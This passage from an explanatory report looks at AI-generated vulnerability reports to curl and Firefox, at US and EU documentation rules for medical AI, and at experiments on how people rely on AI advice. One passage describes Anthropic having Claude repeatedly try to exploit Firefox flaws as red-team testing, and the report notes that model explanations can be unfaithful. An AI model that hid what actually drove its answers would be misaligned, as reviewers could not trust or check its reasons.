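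Such a request would have been disastrous for curl in 2025, but Anthropic's reports came with tests. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* explains that these let its engineers verify and reproduce each problem quickly, and they began to add fixes within hours. Mozilla's team told Anthropic that three things had been key to trusting the reports:

- minimal test cases, cut down to what is needed to trigger the fault
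- detailed proofs of concept, which demonstrate the fault
- candidate fixes

In November, curl received a similar batch from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks open-source projects that sign up for it. The email listed 45 "vulnerabilities", each with a reproducing test and many with a proposed fix. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Maintainers' verdict | Firefox, 112 reports | curl, 45 reports |
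|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 22 (20%) | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bug | 90 (80%) | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug, or completely wrong | None reported | 4 (9%) |

The false alarm rate for curl depends on whether a report counts as right for finding any fault in the code or only for finding a vulnerability. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real fault, but only five identified a vulnerability. The curl project had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have qualified a year earlier.

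The two batches had similar shares of ordinary bugs, but Mozilla was enthusiastic, while Stenberg wondered whether curl should stay in the programme. One likely reason is that Mozilla had agreed to take crashes of uncertain importance, while the email to curl presented all 45 findings as vulnerabilities. Firefox's flaws were also more serious. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high severity, while curl rated all five of its flaws as low.

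Neither case is an experiment, and the reports with tests also came from stronger models and from senders the maintainers knew, so it is hard to say how much of the maintainers' trust came from the tests. But Mozilla's earlier experience suggests that running tests matters a lot. When it had older models, such as GPT-4, look for flaws by reading code, they produced too many false positives for the method to be practical. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its later success to better models and to a system in which the AI writes and runs tests, then drops the suspected flaws it can't reproduce.

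### What the label costs

Calling a fault a vulnerability creates extra work for maintainers, even if the fix is simple. They must agree on how severe the fault is, publish an advisory and register it as a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. If every fault is reported as a vulnerability, maintainers may also stop taking the word seriously, much as clinicians come to ignore alerts.

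In September 2026, the security company Aisle sent curl 160 problems it had found with AI, labelled as ordinary bugs. Many came with fixes. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 25 September, the maintainers agreed that most were genuine and chose which to fix first, "with no rush". The batch was more than three times the size of Anthropic's but caused much less strain.

When reporters mislabel a flaw's severity, they usually overstate it. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Maintainers can therefore usually trust that a flaw rated "low" is no worse than that, but they need to check one rated "high".

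### Whether the fault matters

A reproducing test shows that a fault can happen, but not that it ever will in normal use. Stenberg complains that many AI reports involve strange combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Others involve a failure that happens every time, so any developer who used curl that way would notice it immediately. The crash in the averaging program is equally unimportant if the program is never given an empty list.

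A test shows how a program behaves, but not whether that behaviour is correct. One of the 45 reports to curl described correct behaviour as a flaw, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. To reject the report, the maintainers had to know how curl was supposed to work.

Proposed fixes need the same judgment. Anthropic recommends automated checks that the original fault is gone and that the program's other tests still pass, but says it can't guarantee that a fix that passes is good enough to use. A few of the fixes sent to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix.

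One way to find out whether a flaw is dangerous is to try to attack the program with it. Anthropic had Claude try this with the Firefox flaws several hundred times, which cost about $4,000. Claude succeeded in two cases, and only with some of the browser's protections removed. The other flaws could still be dangerous, because a more skilled attacker or a newer model might succeed.

Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if the crash shows certain warning signs. It assumes that an attacker could exploit such a bug with enough effort, and generally doesn't attempt the attack itself. Of the 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found for one Firefox release, Mozilla rated 180 as high, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A single high-severity bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, since an attacker would also have to get past its other defences.

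Mozilla would rather overrate some bugs than underrate a dangerous one, while curl increasingly refuses to treat unlikely problems as vulnerabilities. Both policies seem reasonable. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and proving that a bug is harmless takes time they could spend fixing it. Curl has far fewer people and can't treat every bug as urgent.

Curl's maintainers still intend to fix the bugs they downgrade, so the policies differ less than they appear to. However, a dangerous bug could get the wrong rating, wait longer for a fix and never appear in a public warning. As a safeguard, Stenberg invites objections in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), and the maintainers will reconsider a rating if someone makes a convincing case.

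### AI comments on new code

Curl also uses AI to review proposed changes before they become part of the program. In another post, *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg says that the review tools regularly point out problems that the maintainers then fix. People still review every change. Separate AI scans of the existing code led to between 200 and 300 fixes in eight to ten months.

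A false alarm probably wastes less time at this stage, because the developer who wrote the change still has the code in mind and can dismiss a bad comment quickly. But Stenberg's account is one team's impression, and people may remember the useful comments better than the ones they skipped.

An experiment could measure whether developers rely appropriately on AI comments about software flaws. All the developers would see AI comments, some of which would be wrong, and half the developers would also get tests they could run. Comparing relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) between the groups would show whether the tests help.

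### Flaws that no report mentions

Testing can prove that a fault exists but cannot prove that none remain. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find no more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Aisle then ran its own system, which produced 29 reports by the next day. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that within days the system had found six vulnerabilities that received CVEs. Aisle sells this system and has a commercial reason to publicise the comparison, but the example still shows that software can contain flaws even when two leading tools find none.

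Curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. One of them was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated as high severity, and it was serious enough for the maintainers to bring the release forward by a few weeks, as Stenberg explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). An Anthropic employee had found it with OSS Scanner and supplied a complete set-up for reproducing it, which Stenberg called "awesome". If the maintainers had ignored AI reports because most of them were not about vulnerabilities, they would have missed this one.

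A system that reports only the flaws it can reproduce with a test will miss some real ones that are hard to trigger. To estimate how many flaws a tool misses, researchers can run it on old code whose flaws are already known. Anthropic did this with earlier versions of Firefox, and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of the known vulnerabilities. But some of these may have been in the model's training data, and this kind of test can't include flaws that nobody has found yet.

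## Documentation that law and regulators require

A test that reproduces a reported flaw can show that the flaw is real, but not how many flaws the tool misses. Users have to look for that figure in the documentation because it describes the whole system. Developers of medical AI have had legal reasons to provide some of this information, but the United States is about to drop one of its requirements and the EU has postponed its own.

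### The FDA's test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat patients, and developers may need its clearance before they can sell such software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding FDA guidance dated 29 January, sets out the agency's current interpretation of those criteria.

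| Criterion | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Doesn't analyse medical images or signals | Reads a radiologist's written report | Reads the scan |
| 2. Works from medical information | Uses symptoms, single test results and guidelines | Uses continuous glucose readings |
| 3. Supports a health professional's decision | Lists treatment options | Gives a directive, or advises patients |
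| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation | Shows how the patient matches a named guideline | Doesn't show which facts about the patient mattered |

To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs about a patient, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies that tested it
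- with each recommendation, the relevant facts about the patient and a note of anything missing or unexpected

The most useful information should come first so that the reader isn't overwhelmed. Software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4 no matter what information it shows, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the information. As a result, small changes to a tool can change how the FDA treats it.

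| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |

National Law Review points out that many health care settings could count as time-critical, so developers still face some uncertainty.

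### A language model's diagnosis under the test

Suppose a doctor tells a language model that a 70-year-old woman has had stiff, painful shoulders every morning for two months and that a blood test shows inflammation. The model answers that she probably has polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease. It gives three reasons and cites a guideline.

The model has received only text and a single test result, so it meets Criterion 1. But the FDA expects medical information to come from well-understood and accepted sources, and it would still regulate a tool whose diagnosis rests on information that nobody can trace to them. Tracing answers to such sources would probably be hard for a model that relies on what it learned in training. It would be easier with a tool like CORA, which answered Chanda and colleagues' exam questions from guidelines and a textbook.

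Strictly, Criterion 3 allows a list of options but not one specific diagnosis. The FDA won't enforce this when only one option is clinically appropriate, for example when the other diagnoses are "highly improbable". Rheumatoid arthritis can look much like polymyalgia in an older patient, so the model should probably list both. A developer who relies on this exception needs a model that can identify when only one answer is plausible, but models' wrong answers often come with high stated confidence. Always showing a list is legally safer, but the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study most often accepted a wrong first diagnosis when they were shown a list.

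Criterion 4 is the hardest to meet. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer discloses that it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, but it still fails the criterion because doctors can't see which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the test cases were separate from the training cases, or which variables influenced the recommendation. Companies that build large language models usually publish much less about their training data.

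The mammogram example seems to require that doctors learn what influenced the software as well as being able to judge the diagnosis. The model's three reasons name some variables, but a model's stated reasons can leave out what actually changed its answer, and the guidance includes no method for checking whether they are faithful.

The citation would have to meet a fairly high standard too. In another of the FDA's examples, a tool ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It fails because doctors can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. A bare reference to a guideline would probably not be enough for the woman with stiff shoulders. The model should link to the text and show which of the guideline's criteria she meets.

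The main weakness of Criterion 4 is that it covers what doctors are able to review but not how they act. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study could see the cited passages, but still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. The FDA mentions automation bias and says that some developers may need to test whether their design works for users. But it doesn't ask for an experiment that includes wrong advice, which is the only way to find out whether doctors reject it. Requiring such an experiment for every tool would bring back much of the burden that Congress wanted to remove, though it might be reasonable for tools that thousands of doctors use.

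Criterion 4 also can't help when the software misses a problem, although the FDA's definition of automation bias includes cases where people fail to act because nothing prompted them to.

Software that advises patients counts as a medical device however well it explains its advice, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. Because device status depends on intended use, a company can argue that its general chatbot isn't meant for diagnosis, even if many people use it for that.

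### Facts about predictive tools in health records

American hospitals have also been able to get information about AI through their record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies this software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

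Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover, including who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer will monitor it. Users must be able to read a plain-language description on the screen or through a link (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). Language models would probably count as predictive tools if the record software's developer supplied them to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*.

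ONC is removing the requirement as part of a wider deregulation that the government expects to save $1.55 billion. The requirement still applies until the new rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*). ONC's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. ONC also argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment.

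A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose AI tools and check their safety, not clinicians treating patients. This is a good argument, because a hospital can use a general error rate to decide whether to buy a tool or where to set its threshold, even though a doctor can't use it to tell which alert is false. Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small hospital may have little power to insist.

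### Model cards and system cards

ONC's critics and supporters both call the 31 facts a "model card". The term comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short document to accompany any trained model, listing its intended uses, training and test data, performance for different groups of people, and known limitations. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, reports false positive and false negative rates by age and gender.

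Those rates can be measured because the program has one task with a yes-or-no answer. A large language model can be used for many tasks, and its developer usually publishes a system card instead. System cards are long and mostly report benchmark scores and the results of safety tests, such as whether the model helps with dangerous requests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, includes scores on a set of health conversations. A doctor can't work out from such a score how often the model would miss a drug interaction or report one that isn't there.

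Even an accurate card can mislead a hospital if the condition is rarer there than in the developer's test. If a sepsis tool catches 80% of cases and correctly clears 90% of patients without sepsis, two thirds of its alarms are correct when 20% of patients have sepsis, but only 14% are when 2% do. A useful card would therefore include both error rates at the threshold the hospital will use and the share of test patients who had the condition.

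### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to give the organisation that deploys it instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the developer measured it, known circumstances that could create risks, and how to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, since the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse with flawed advice.

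Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to reveal the model's inner workings, so the organisation could comply without knowing whether the model's stated reasons were faithful to how it produced its output.

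This right covers only uses on a particular list in the Act, which includes systems that triage emergency patients and systems that help judges research the law. The list doesn't include a lawyer's own research tool. Most diagnostic software isn't on it either, and is high-risk because it is a regulated medical device. So a patient who wants to know why such software suggested cancer would usually have to rely on other laws or on the doctor.

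An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

| Rule | Who gets the information | Information on errors | Status in early December 2026 |
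|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Health professionals | Results of clinical studies | Current, but the guidance is not binding |
| US health-record rule | Users of certified software | Measures of performance | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| EU instructions for use | Organisations that deploy the AI | Accuracy, and how the developer measured it | Postponed to 2027 or 2028 |
| EU right to an explanation | People affected by a decision | None required | Depends on the high-risk uses postponed to December 2027 |

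None of these rules clearly requires developers to report false positive and false negative rates for the user's own patients. The EU's wording comes closest, but a developer could comply by reporting only overall accuracy, which doesn't show how errors divide between the two types.

### Whether documentation changes reliance

In the most direct experiment, run in 2024 and reported in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students on a Canadian database course a tutor built on GPT-4. The 199 students who completed the assignment answered a hard question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. Beforehand, some read the full instructions the tutor's designers had given it, some read a short summary of its goals and restrictions, and the rest read an unrelated text. Separately, the tutor's replies to about half the students included a reminder to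 check its accuracy.

The tutor often explained the question badly. Scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after students used it, while their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Neither disclosure changed the scores. Students who had read the full instructions gained less confidence than those who had read the unrelated text, and were more likely to rephrase the question instead of pasting it in.

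The disclosures also raised expectations. Before using the tutor, students who had read a disclosure rated it more helpful than other students did, but they lowered their ratings more afterwards. This makes sense, because a description of what a tutor is for can easily sound like a promise that it works.

Scores fell by 0.05 with the reminders and by 0.14 without them. The paper concludes that reminders improved performance, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). With about 100 students in each group, the 95% interval for the benefit runs from roughly zero to 0.18. It is also unclear whether the reminders made students better at recognising bad advice or just less willing to follow any. Students with the reminders changed slightly fewer answers than those without (1.04 against 1.26), but this difference could be due to chance.

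Neither disclosure included the tutor's error rate, although many students wanted to know it. They asked for "statistics on its accuracy", a confidence percentage for each answer, and reports of mistakes that other students had found. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would count against the tutor and not the student.

There is little evidence that general documentation helps users decide which answers to follow, and newer experiments don't settle the question. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment never had to judge an answer, and the physicians who saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy in a 2026 trial also saw a rating for each recommendation. General documentation could have a larger effect on which tools hospitals buy, but none of these experiments examined that.

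### Reporting errors

Documentation written before a product's release can't include errors that appear later, so developers and regulators depend on reports from users. The simplest way to report an error is the thumbs-down button, but Penda's clinicians rated only one AI response in eight. Developers also learn little from a rating unless the user explains what was wrong.

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their medical devices. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily through its MedWatch programme. Software that passes the four-criteria test isn't a device, so its developer has no duty to report. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days.

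The FDA's medical device reports provide limited evidence about AI safety problems. Handley and colleagues read 429 reports for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024). About a quarter described a problem that might have involved the AI, and about a third contained too little information to tell. The error rate also can't be calculated from the number of reports, because nobody records how often each device was right.

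Voluntary reports are especially likely to leave out misses. Doctors know about a false alarm when they dismiss it, but they may not discover for months that they trusted a false all-clear, and may then blame their own judgment. Similarly, if a doctor follows a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot, the patient's record may show only the doctor's mistake.

Routine checks can find more than voluntary reports. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide in advance whether to pay for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review, according to records that Nonalgorithmic describes. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Some of these may not have been errors, because the system might be designed to pass unclear cases to a person. The public learned of the problems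 in this pilot only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. According to the records, Medicare had also sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the first three months, partly over denials that appeared to be wrong.
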